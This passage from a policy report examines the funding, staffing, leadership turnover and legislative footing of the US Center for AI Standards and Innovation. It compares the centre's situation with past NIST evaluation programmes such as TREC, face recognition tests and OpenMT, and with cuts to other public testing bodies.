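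It is also about $1.4 million a month short of the president's request. Over three months the shortfall exceeds $4 million, roughly the cost of replacing the small portfolio of tests in the earlier example for a year. A cyber range that takes five months to build and lasts six leaves almost no time for such a delay.

After the budget passes, NIST says, the agency drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress must approve it before the money reaches NIST. In June 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year, Gates and Szakal listed the 2026 plan as under review in the executive branch.

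Agencies can keep some unspent money after the fiscal year ends in September. NIST carried $81 million of laboratory funds from 2025 into 2026, so expiring money is less of a problem for CAISI than not knowing how much it will get next. That uncertainty gives a manager good reason to put off hiring a network engineer or signing a contract for a new range.

A shutdown is worse, because staff whose funding has lapsed generally can't work. If a developer offers a model during a shutdown, the weeks set aside for testing may pass with nobody there to do it. Under OpenAI's plan for mandatory evaluations, the developer could then release the model without penalty.

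The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that the loan's stated purposes included creating evaluation tools and testing models. Borrowing makes sense for something an agency buys once, such as the software that runs its tests, but it is a poor way to pay for tests that stop being useful and have to be replaced. The agency may still be repaying the loan for one test when it has to build the next.

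CAISSI might have to repay much of its loan. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund began requiring repayment of at least 50% on new investments in February 2024 and has given priority to full repayment since May 2025. If the 2024 rule applied to CAISSI's loan, the centre would have to repay at least $5 million, or half a year's appropriation. It can't count on a second loan either. Congress gave the fund $1 billion in 2021 but only $5 million in 2026, half the size of CAISSI's loan.

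### What $20 million or $100 million would buy

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He and Lori Trahan put that amount in their draft Great American AI Act for each year from 2027 to 2029.

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of the cost. It took the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations, and compared its staffing figures with those of bodies such as AISI. A "limited" centre that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" one that did everything in the plan would cost $84 million. IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year, which gives a rough idea of what each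 sum means in people:

| Yearly sum | Where the figure comes from | Experts it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 28 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 57 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 74 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 240 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 285 |

The real numbers would be lower, because the table leaves no money for computing power or outside contractors. The $20 million is also less than IFP's minimum. It would cover the $5.1 million in the earlier example for a small portfolio replaced every six months, but the centre also has to write standards, assess Chinese models and deal with industry and foreign partners.

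IFP's $84 million estimate covers far more than dangerous-capability tests, but for cyber work at least, it is more likely to be too low than too high. The four main lines of work come to $52 million before support staff, computing and contracts, and $38 million of that is for building and running evaluations and standards. IFP assumes that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so their builders can move on to other jobs. The evidence from hacking tests suggests otherwise. AISI's hardest range did not reveal the limits of the first models it was used on, and a centre that needs a new range every six months can't release its builders.

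IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the national budget. That figure is a poor guide to how much the United States needs to spend, because a cyber range doesn't cost more to build in a country with a larger budget.

Support for more money is broad but vague. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, urged House appropriators to give NIST and CAISSI more than they had received for 2026, but didn't name a figure.

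### Who would do the work

CAISI is small even by NIST's standards. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI had fewer than about 70 people in mid-2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* counts all the agency's AI staff together and lists 93 posts in 2026, with funding for the equivalent of 82 full-time employees. The president's request would add 34 posts.

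NIST, the agency that houses the centre, had 2,675 posts in its laboratory account in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a drop of 8%. The group of programmes that includes AI, quantum science and biotechnology lost only 12 of its 385 posts, or about 3%. These figures don't separate dismissals from resignations and retirements, or show how many of the people who left had worked on AI testing.

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. The normal federal pay scale in Washington topped out at $195,200 in 2025. IFP uses that figure as the middle of its range for technical staff and says senior researchers and team leaders would need more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that he wanted the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service before they return to industry or research.

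Tours of duty would bring in people who know how current models work, and they may be easier to accept than a career in government. But temporary staff are better suited to building tests than to keeping them secret. If each test lasts six months, someone who stays two years might see four versions, then return to a developer knowing what the hidden questions looked like. Testers who hope to work for one of the companies also have a reason to avoid annoying it. The centre could reduce both risks by letting temporary staff build tests while permanent staff chose which questions to use and kept the final set.

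The centre can also borrow people from universities and non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from other agencies that keep paying their salaries. IFP considers these stopgaps too small even for its limited centre. Other agencies also want the same people. Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the BRIDGE AI Act, which would have CISA pilot a programme to recruit AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies.

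H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That could cover the leaders of a few test-building teams, but not a staff of 57, let alone 285, if most of them had offers from industry. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because, he said, the right number wasn't yet clear.

In July, Transformer reported that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Some recruits may therefore care less about money than about being able to work without interference, and the centre's recent record on interference is discouraging.

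### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, partly because the administration disliked his former employer, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head.

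The Senate confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, only in May. He also has to run the rest of NIST, an agency with about 2,700 posts. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had lost other staff.

An acting head can keep tests running, but someone who may soon hand over the job will find it harder to choose which test to retire or to commit a small budget to a range that won't be ready for five months. The removal of Burns probably did more harm than the vacancy itself, because the centre most needs people with recent experience at a frontier developer, and they have now seen one of their peers lose the post within a week of taking it.

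### What H.R. 9363 would secure

The executive branch created CAISI, and a Commerce Secretary was able to change its name and purpose by announcement. The June text of House bill H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Department to establish a centre within NIST and give it a list of legal duties. A later secretary would then need Congress to change the law to close the centre.

The bill requires the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with organisations that can develop or evaluate frontier systems. Under these agreements, the centre could run classified and unclassified evaluations for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That would give it a clear mandate to test for nuclear risks, which NIST's description of the centre doesn't mention. But the bill doesn't provide the secure computers or cleared staff that classified tests require, and developers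 could still refuse to take part.

It would also exempt information that companies provide from the Freedom of Information Act. This could make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models, though it would make the centre harder for outsiders to check.

The protection would be temporary because the whole section expires five years after it becomes law. The bill authorises money for six fiscal years, 2027 to 2032. If it became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last of those years. The hiring powers, the director's place in White House discussions and the exemption for company information would all lapse then. The bill doesn't specify what would happen to information that companies had already supplied.

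Authorisation also doesn't guarantee money. The centre has received $10 million a year for three years without it, and appropriators could keep giving $10 million even if Congress authorised $20 million or $100 million. Authorisation would help the centre compete for funds each year and reassure recruits that their jobs would still exist in a few years, but it wouldn't prevent stopgap funding bills or government shutdowns.

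### Why the larger sums were withdrawn

Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" when the House Science Committee debated it in June. He offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* quotes him as saying that no one could yet know how much the centre needed, but the amount should be clearer by the time the bill was ready for the full House. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill.

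Transformer gives a more technical reason. House rules kept the committee from authorising more than the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The two explanations are compatible, but the ceiling is the harder obstacle because a better cost estimate would answer Obernolte's doubts without raising the limit.

Congress could have asked for such an estimate, but the bill leaves funding recommendations to an optional study of moving the centre. Meanwhile, the House Science Committee's record of the session shows that members expanded the centre's job by adding work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment on loan repayment but withdrew it.

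In September Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped to combine the bill with related ones for a House vote in December. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse, so the sponsors may have to start again.

The next Congress could be more generous to the agencies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House. Lofgren has said she would have voted for the $100 million. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, suggests putting proper funding for CAISSI into bills that keep the government running, because those are hard for a president to veto. That would get the centre money sooner than a separate AI bill might, but the funding would still depend on a yearly negotiation.

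### Four possible remedies

Congress could give the centre several years' money at once. The Commerce Department already has some multi-year funds. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would let the International Trade Administration keep $102 million of its 2027 budget available until September 2028. NIST can already carry money over, so a longer deadline alone would do little for the centre. It would need the money in advance, for example $60 million to cover three years at the level in H.R. 9363. The main drawback is that the $60 million would have to fit into one year's budget, when House appropriators want to cut NIST's laboratories by more than $100 million. Congress can also take such money back, as it did with $100 million from the Technology Modernization Fund in 2024.

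Developers could pay for the centre through fees instead. The Patent and Trademark Office, also part of the Commerce Department, covers its whole budget of about $5.2 billion from fees, according to the House Appropriations Committee. If the five developers known to have testing agreements with CAISI split the cost equally, each would pay $5.2 million a year for IFP's limited centre or $16.8 million for the equipped one. Congress would have to let the centre keep the fees, because money that agencies collect normally goes to the Treasury.

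Fees make the tester depend on the companies it tests. Inventors can't get an American patent anywhere else, but a developer can leave a voluntary testing programme and stop paying. A compulsory charge based on revenue would solve this, because refusing a test wouldn't lower a company's bill. H.R. 9363 doesn't give the centre power to impose such a charge, and the bill's sponsors have presented the centre as non-regulatory.

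A fixed term for the director would address the events of April more directly. H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, to appoint a director with suitable experience within three months, but it sets no term and no limit on dismissal. A five-year term would be longer than a president's, but it would not have stopped Fall from resigning, and the White House could still dismiss a director after four days unless the law also restricted the reasons for removal. Such a restriction might not survive in court, given recent Supreme Court decisions that have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

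The remaining option is a legal duty to keep the tests current. H.R. 9363 comes close by requiring a research programme to benchmark what AI systems can do "over time", but the centre could satisfy that with tests that every leading model passes. A stricter law could require the centre to have, in each field of risk, at least one test that the best models can't yet complete, and to report to Congress whenever it lacks one. The bill already calls for an annual report on the centre's goals and measures of success, so this would add little paperwork. Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the Energy Department a similar duty for tests of nuclear risk, but Trump cancelled it with a memorandum of his own, which he couldn't have done if the duty had been set by statute.

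But Congress can impose a duty without paying for it, as the House committee showed when it added to the centre's work and left the $20 million unchanged. A centre short of money might obey the law as cheaply as possible, by writing more exam questions and building fewer cyber ranges. If the same law stated the duty's estimated cost, Congress could at least see each year how far its appropriation fell short.

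## Government AI test programmes that ended and those that lasted

A legal duty to keep AI tests current would be new, but NIST has done this kind of work since the late 1960s, when it began evaluating automated fingerprint matching. It has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems. Some series have lasted for decades, while others stopped after a few years. None of the older series measured dangerous capabilities, but they all needed the same recurring work and steady funding that tests of those capabilities need.

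### The Text REtrieval Conference

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has tested search technology every year since 1992. It grew out of a project at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which paid Donna Harman of NIST to build a large collection of documents. Harman persuaded DARPA to share the collection, and NIST built a public competition around it. Until then, the largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. The first TREC used about 750,000, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). Companies had little reason to build such a collection, because their competitors would have benefited too.

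A TREC test consists of a set of documents, a set of topics that describe what a searcher wants to know, and a record of which documents are relevant to each topic. NIST hires assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, to write topics and judge relevance. They can't read hundreds of thousands of documents for every topic, so NIST pools the top results from the competing systems and the assessors judge only those. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

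This shortcut could be unfair to a system that finds documents no other system finds. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, describe how a check on the 1996 test compared each system's score with and without the relevant documents that only it had found. The difference averaged 0.5% and never exceeded 3.5%. But by 2005, some collections had grown so large compared with the pools that the results could be invalid. The organisers have tried several other ways of choosing which documents to judge.

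TREC stays current by replacing its tasks. Each year it runs several "tracks", each a group of tasks on one kind of search. It has had about 70 tracks in 34 years, and none has run more than 12 times. The original task, a one-off search on an arbitrary subject, ended in 1999 after eight rounds. By 2025 several of the ten tracks tested language models. For one of these, NIST's assessors wrote a question, sent it to three current models and kept rewriting it until none gave a satisfactory answer. Writers of dangerous-capability tests could work the same way, though later models may be able to answer questions that today's can't.

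Every TREC track has to reapply each year. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) warns that the committee will generally have to end an existing track to make room for a new one. Retiring a test is therefore routine and doesn't imply that it failed. The call also requires every proposal to include a plan for writing topics and marking results without NIST's help, because NIST can't predict how much staff time it will have. Volunteers coordinate the tracks, which would be harder to arrange for tests that require security clearances.

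Participation in TREC has also risen and fallen, from a peak of 121 groups in 2011 to 46 in 2023 and 73 in 2025. The 2025 meeting took place online in December, after what Soboroff and Awad call "an uncertain and challenging calendar". NIST has scheduled the 2026 conference for 16–18 November and is planning a 2027 round.

TREC's hardest problem now is scoring answers that systems write themselves, a problem it shares with dangerous-capability testing. Researchers can reuse old relevance judgments to score a system that returns a list of documents, but when a system writes its own answer, an assessor has to read each new answer and check which of the required facts it contains. Soboroff and Awad describe this work as labour-intensive and say it doesn't produce reusable tests. TREC planned a 2026 track on automated marking, but NIST told applicants for 2027 that matching past rankings isn't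 enough to show that an automated marker works.

### What TREC cost and what it returned

Rowe and colleagues estimate that TREC cost $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. That is about $1.5 million a year, or somewhat over $2 million in today's money. The cheapest version of the small test portfolio in the earlier example would cost close to that.

The researchers estimated the benefits by imagining that TREC had never existed and asking people in the field how much its resources had been worth to them. They received 404 responses and used the 93 from the United States. The benefits to the organisations that responded came to $3.35 for each dollar spent on TREC. Extending the results to similar organisations raised the figure to $5.07. Both figures discount later costs and benefits by 7% a year.

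These figures are uncertain because NIST commissioned the study, almost all respondents had used TREC's collections, and few people can accurately price a free resource. However, the ratios leave out any benefit to the public. Respondents guessed that TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. If they were right, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours of searching.

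The yearly estimates are more useful for judging how a test's value changes over time. Among the surveyed organisations, estimated benefits peaked at $9.4 million in 2001 and fell to $6.4 million in 2009, while the cost of running TREC rose slightly. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. TREC could continue despite this because academic researchers still found it useful. A dangerous-capability test that fell behind the leading companies would lose its main purpose, even if it continued to run every year.

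### Face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests are the closest precedent for a held-out test. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. The series includes an early programme called FERET and vendor tests in 2000, 2002 and 2006. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* describes how that year's test used sequestered data. By 2018 the main test of searching for a face in a large database used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*).

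The tests now run continuously under two new names, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. In the main tracks, NIST accepts one submission from each developer every four months, which makes it harder to learn about the hidden photographs through repeated submissions.

NIST has interrupted the programme at least once, in August 2025, when it put its face and iris tests on hold for a system upgrade (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). It was publishing face results again by early 2026, and in August 2026 the French company Idemia was advertising its first places in the latest ones (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026). The tests have lasted partly because developers want good NIST scores to help sell their products.

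Face recognition is also easier to test indefinitely than dangerous capabilities are. The test uses photographs, so nobody has to write questions, and the correct answer is the identity of the person shown. NIST can make a search harder by adding more people to the database, whereas a chemistry examiner has to think of a harder question. Developers also have less to gain from a high score for weapons knowledge, so a testing centre can't count on the same commercial interest to keep them taking part.

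### Tests that ended with a task or a sponsor's project

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) tested whether software could extract facts from text, such as who had attacked whom in a news report. A Navy laboratory organised seven of them between 1987 and 1998 with DARPA's money (Grishman, 2025, *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction*). The government consulted the participating research groups when it designed the tasks (Sundheim, *The Message Understanding Conferences*), and the organisers scored each system against an answer key prepared by hand.

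The organisers updated the test by changing its subject and asking for more detail. In 1989 a system had to fill in 10 blanks about each naval event. By 1993 one of the two tasks had 47 blanks and more than 40 pages of instructions, and most groups spent six months preparing for it. At a meeting that December, DARPA and the researchers decided to make the next test simpler and more practical.

Volunteers from 15 organisations, many of which had competed in earlier rounds, annotated practice articles for that test. Some worked on the same articles so the organisers could measure how often the annotators agreed. This exposed problems before the formal test. Grishman and Sundheim explain in *Message Understanding Conference* that the planners dropped two of three proposed measures of deeper understanding, partly because annotators struggled to apply them consistently.

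One task in the 1995 round was clearly saturated. Systems had to find the names of people, organisations and places. The best system found 96% of them, and 97% of its answers were correct. Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in repeating the task under the same rules. But Grishman's own team did relatively well on the harder task of piecing together which executives had changed jobs, and its system found only 47% of the required information. The organisers could therefore retire one test and still have good reason to continue the programme.

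Grishman doesn't give a reason for the end of MUC in 1998, but similar work continued in Automatic Content Extraction, which ran from 1999 to 2008. It covered a wider range of news and later added Chinese and Arabic. The Text Analysis Conference then took over this line of testing. MUC is therefore better described as a stage in a longer effort than as a programme the government abandoned.

Other tests stopped when the research project they served was over. NIST evaluated translation systems for a series of DARPA programmes:

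| DARPA programme | Years | What NIST tested |
|---|---|---|
| TRANSTAC | 2006–2010 | Spoken translation between American troops and local civilians |
| GALE | 2006–2011 | Translation of speech and text |
| MADCAT | 2008–2013 | Translation of Arabic document images |
| BOLT | 2011–2015 | Translation of informal text and live conversation |
| LORELEI | 2016–2019 | Tools for languages with little available data |

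NIST's open speech recognition challenges of 2020 and 2021 had a similar sponsor. They accompanied MATERIAL, a programme of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm (NIST, *OpenASR21 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, 2021). The 2020 challenge covered ten languages, including Amharic, Pashto and Somali. Its organisers, Peterson, Tong and Yu, suggested in *OpenASR20* (2021) that providing computing power might encourage more groups to take part.

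A test for evaluating a sponsor's contractors can reasonably end when their contracts do. But the government will keep needing to know what new AI models can do, so funding dangerous-capability tests through a series of fixed-term research projects would be risky.

### Tests that stopped while people still needed them

NIST's Open Machine Translation evaluation began in 2001 as part of a DARPA programme, and NIST took charge of it from 2006. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which collects and distributes language data, supplied news articles and human translations for comparison. According to LDC, NIST compiled these into test packages and wrote the scoring software. The last regular round was in 2012. NIST's *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* (2010), which it updated in 2024, lists a special challenge in 2015 as the latest event.

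The open series probably lost staff time to NIST's work for an outside sponsor, which may explain why it stopped after 2015 while the sponsored evaluations continued. In a 2014 notice, Audrey Tong, one of the organisers at NIST, told participants that changes to NIST's other translation commitments had forced "yet another schedule change". NIST was still evaluating systems for DARPA at the time. The delay pushed the test into January 2015, but it also gave NIST time to make the test of telephone conversations five times as large.

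OpenMT is the clearest example of a government test series that stopped while its subject still needed testing. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) describes a competing academic evaluation that held its first event in 2005 and still makes new test sets by hand every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a translation system, and its inventors tested it on WMT's 2014 test sets. The end of OpenMT did little harm because researchers could use WMT instead. A classified weapons test would have no such substitute if the government let it lapse.

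It is less clear why NIST ended Rich Transcription, its series on turning speech into readable text. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists rounds from 2002 to 2009. NIST ran the first rounds for a DARPA speech programme, using recordings of news broadcasts and telephone calls. In late 2004 the series covered English, Mandarin and Arabic, but from 2005 it tested only recordings of meetings in English. NIST gives no reason for stopping. The task was not solved in every language, since in 2020 IARPA still wanted tests of speech recognition in less-studied languages, but that doesn't show that anyone still needed the narrower test of English meetings.

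The Text Analysis Conference (TAC) may not have ended. NIST created it in 2008 out of TREC and an earlier conference on summarising documents, according to NIST's *TAC 2008 Preface*. Like TREC's, its tracks changed over the years, from summarising news to finding drug interactions. The most recent round on record, the fifteenth, closed with a workshop on 13 November 2023 and had support from the Defense Department, according to NIST's *Fifteenth Text Analysis Conference (TAC 2023)*.

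NIST's *Text Analysis Conference*, the programme's home page, still listed that round as current when NIST last updated it in October 2024. One of the round's three tracks, on rewriting medical abstracts in plain language, moved to TREC in 2024. NIST's *TRECVID 2026* still includes TAC in the name of a joint workshop planned for November 2026. TAC is best described as dormant.

These three series lapsed without a public decision to close them. In 2012 NIST wrote that Rich Transcription "continues to this day", three years after its last listed round. In March 2025 it still classed OpenMT as a current activity, ten years after the final challenge. Outsiders relying on these descriptions could have thought a test was still in use when nobody was maintaining it. Whoever maintains dangerous-capability tests could avoid this by publishing when they last ran and last replaced each test, even if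 the contents were secret.

### How old test data stays available

Test data can remain available after the programme that produced it ends. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania uses membership fees and licence sales to non-members to keep supplying data sets after the agencies that paid for them have moved on to other work. NIST's *Past TAC Data* directs researchers to the consortium for most of TAC's 2009–2022 material on extracting facts from text. NIST itself distributes some of the other data to people who sign an agreement.

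Access to old data is valuable. Researchers tested several years of search systems on TREC's original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Without that collection, they could not have told whether the systems had improved or the tests had become easier.

The consortium's funding method would not transfer easily to a secret test, because the consortium earns money by giving many customers copies of the data, which the custodian of a secret test can't do. Fees for old data also don't pay for new tests. The consortium could keep OpenMT's past material available, but that did not lead NIST to hold another round.

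### Recent lapses

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Energy Department to plan and, as far as its budget allowed, build AI evaluation tools and testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The order also required NIST to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

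The instruction lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The instruction lapsed for political reasons, not because anyone had solved the problem or finished the project. But the repeal alone isn't evidence that the department discarded its tools or dismissed the people who wrote them.

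Some of the nuclear work continued, including the nuclear agency's classifier project with Anthropic. The separate instructions for nuclear testing in Biden's national security memorandum stayed in force until June 2026. A statutory programme like the one in S. 2938 would be harder to cancel.

It is unclear whether two NIST pilots from 2024 are still running. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) examines the effects of AI systems, and the GenAI Challenge tests software that generates content and software that tries to detect it. In late 2026 a NIST web page still described both as major recent efforts, but the page was outdated. It called the US AI Safety Institute "new", although the government had dropped that name in June 2025. The page is therefore weak evidence that the pilots are active, but it does not show that either was cancelled.

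NIST set up its AI safety consortium in 2024 so that companies, universities and other organisations could contribute to measurement standards for AI safety. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST published no records of its meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026, after a quiet period, NIST revived it as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, changed its scope and invited new members.

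The renamed consortium has six task groups, which cover testing and evaluation, the science of measurement, chemical and biological security, AI's risks and impacts, the bias and limitations of generative tools, and documentation. Existing members don't have to reapply, but they must accept the changes in writing. The consortium survived a change of administration in a form that suited the new one. Its long membership list is weak evidence of its output, and it is a forum for advice, so its return doesn't mean that anyone is maintaining a test.

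### Features and outcomes

The table compares the seven older series, along with the Energy Department's task. NIST's new AITE programme is too young to include.

| Programme | Organiser and sponsor | Test material | How it was refreshed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, since 1992 | NIST, with money from DARPA and other agencies | Topics and judgments, many by paid assessors | New topics; tracks reapply every year | Running |
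| Face recognition, vendor tests since 2000 | NIST | Hidden photographs | Larger and more varied image sets | Running |
| MUC, 1987–1998 | Navy laboratory, for DARPA | Messages and news, with answer keys made by hand | New subjects and tasks | Replaced by Automatic Content Extraction |
| Automatic Content Extraction, 1999–2008 | NIST | Annotated news from the Linguistic Data Consortium | More languages and types of event | Replaced by TAC |
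| OpenMT, 2001–2015 | NIST, at first for DARPA | News and human translations, mostly from the consortium | New test sets | Dormant, though WMT continues |
| Rich Transcription, 2002–2009 | NIST, at first for DARPA | Recorded speech | New recordings and languages, then only English meetings | Dormant; reason unknown |
| TAC, 2008–2023 | NIST, with Defense Department support | Varied by track | Changing tracks | Dormant; one track moved to TREC |
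| Energy Department tools, 2023–2025 | Energy Department, under a presidential order | Tools for weapons and infrastructure threats | No lasting duty to update them | Duty repealed; fate of the tools unclear |

Regularly replacing the tests was not enough by itself to keep a series running, since MUC, OpenMT and TAC all changed their tests and still stopped. Being run by NIST was not enough either, since the agency runs both series that continue but also ran four of the five that ended or went dormant. TAC even had the same system of changing tracks as TREC.

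The surviving programmes have two things in common. NIST has kept each of them going as its own programme, beyond the life of any single research project, and people outside government still use the results to publish research or sell software. NIST also ran OpenMT as its own programme after 2006, but researchers who wanted a translation test could use WMT instead. This explanation fits the record, but it is easy to find an explanation once the outcomes are known.

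Seven series are too few to test an explanation of why two survived. If three of the seven had some feature that made no difference, the chance that both survivors would be among those three is still one in seven. Anyone who compares seven such features should therefore expect about one to seem to explain survival by chance alone. The series aren't independent, either. MUC led to Automatic Content Extraction and then to TAC, which also grew out of TREC, and most of the series relied on the same agency for staff. All seven were voluntary and could publish their results, which a test of weapons knowledge often can't.

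A longer list of test series suggests that stopping is common. In *Benchmark Tests* (2007, last updated March 2008), NIST's speech group listed nine series as ongoing, and at least five have since stopped. The group had already closed four others, none of which had lasted more than about six years.

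## What cuts did to public testing in other fields

Most of NIST's dormant test series stopped without a public decision to end them. Four American programmes outside AI left a clearer record of what happens when public testing loses money, staff or political support: a national school test, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, a database of software flaws and an office that advised Congress on technology.

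### The Nation's Report Card

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), also called the Nation's Report Card, measures what American pupils know in reading, mathematics and other subjects. It reports results for the country, the states and some large cities, but not for individual pupils. Officials keep most questions secret so they can reuse them to track changes over time, and after each round they publish some and replace them. NAEP is the closest organisational model for dangerous-capability testing because it relies on hidden questions and divides the work among several bodies.

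| Job | Who does it for NAEP |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to test and when | The National Assessment Governing Board |
| Writing the questions | Contractors, within limits set by the board |
| Supervising the contractors and protecting the questions | The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the Education Department |
| Giving the test in schools | Contractors' field staff |
| Setting the score that counts as "proficient" | The board |
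| Acting on the results | Congress, states and school districts, if they choose |

A similar board for AI could choose which dangers to test, set the thresholds and decide when a test has become too easy. CAISI or another agency would be the custodian, and laboratories or companies would write the tests. The test writers would then have no say in whether their own work needed replacing, and the staff who ran a test would not decide which score counted as dangerous.

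The model is less suited to the speed of AI development. In May 2026 the board was planning tests for 2032, which is reasonable because pupils' abilities change slowly. If a cyber range stayed useful for six months, the board, which meets every three months, would have to replace it at every second meeting. Pupils also have little reason to prepare for a test that gives them no score, while a developer's product launch may depend on the result of an AI test.

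A separate board gave NAEP only partial protection from cuts. Layoffs at the Education Department in March 2025 left just two senior staff assigned to the programme, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2025). On 21 April the National Assessment Governing Board (2025) revised its test schedule, citing the department's "stated need to find efficiencies", as quoted by K-12 Dive. APM Reports (2025) found that the board had cancelled more than a dozen tests in a programme that costs about $190 million a year. The board changed only tests that the law doesn't require, so the main reading and mathematics tests survived.

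Cancelling tests saved less money than you might expect from the number cancelled. KQED reports that the contracts pay for tasks, not for each test. Cancelling the 2028 fourth-grade science test removes the work of writing its questions, but field staff still have to visit schools for the reading and mathematics tests. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities also share costs, such as paying the staff who host and monitor them, so dropping one set of questions would save little.

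The programme has partly recovered. The department approved at least eight more posts to meet the legal requirements for 2026 and 2028, and Marty West, the board's vice-chair, said he was confident that it would meet its deadlines. NCES scheduled the 2026 tests for January to March, with the first results due in early 2027, K-12 Dive reported. The board also asked Congress to move the 2028 round to 2029, away from federal elections. In May 2026 it restored state-level tests of 12th-grade reading and mathematics for 2032, according to K-12 Dive. The board could choose which tests to drop, but it couldn't prevent the cuts because the Education Secretary controlled the staff.

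### What the law protected at the Pentagon

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The office oversees the military's tests of new weapons and reports the results to Congress. By law, its director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and must have "sufficient professional staff" (U.S. Code).

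On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to eliminate any "non-statutory or redundant functions". His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. It also ended contractor support within seven days and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

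The law protected the office best where its wording was specific.

| Subject | What the law required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An office with a director | Both remained |
| Annual report | Delivery by 31 January | The 2025 report is dated March 2026 |
| Staff | "Sufficient" staff | 30 civilian posts in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Openness | An unclassified report to Congress | The office still produced one, but later took its reports off its public website |
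| Weapons bought through a fast-track process | No explicit duty to oversee them | The office covered 15 of about 110 programmes in February 2026 |

The staffing figures come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the delivery date from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The number of weapons programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

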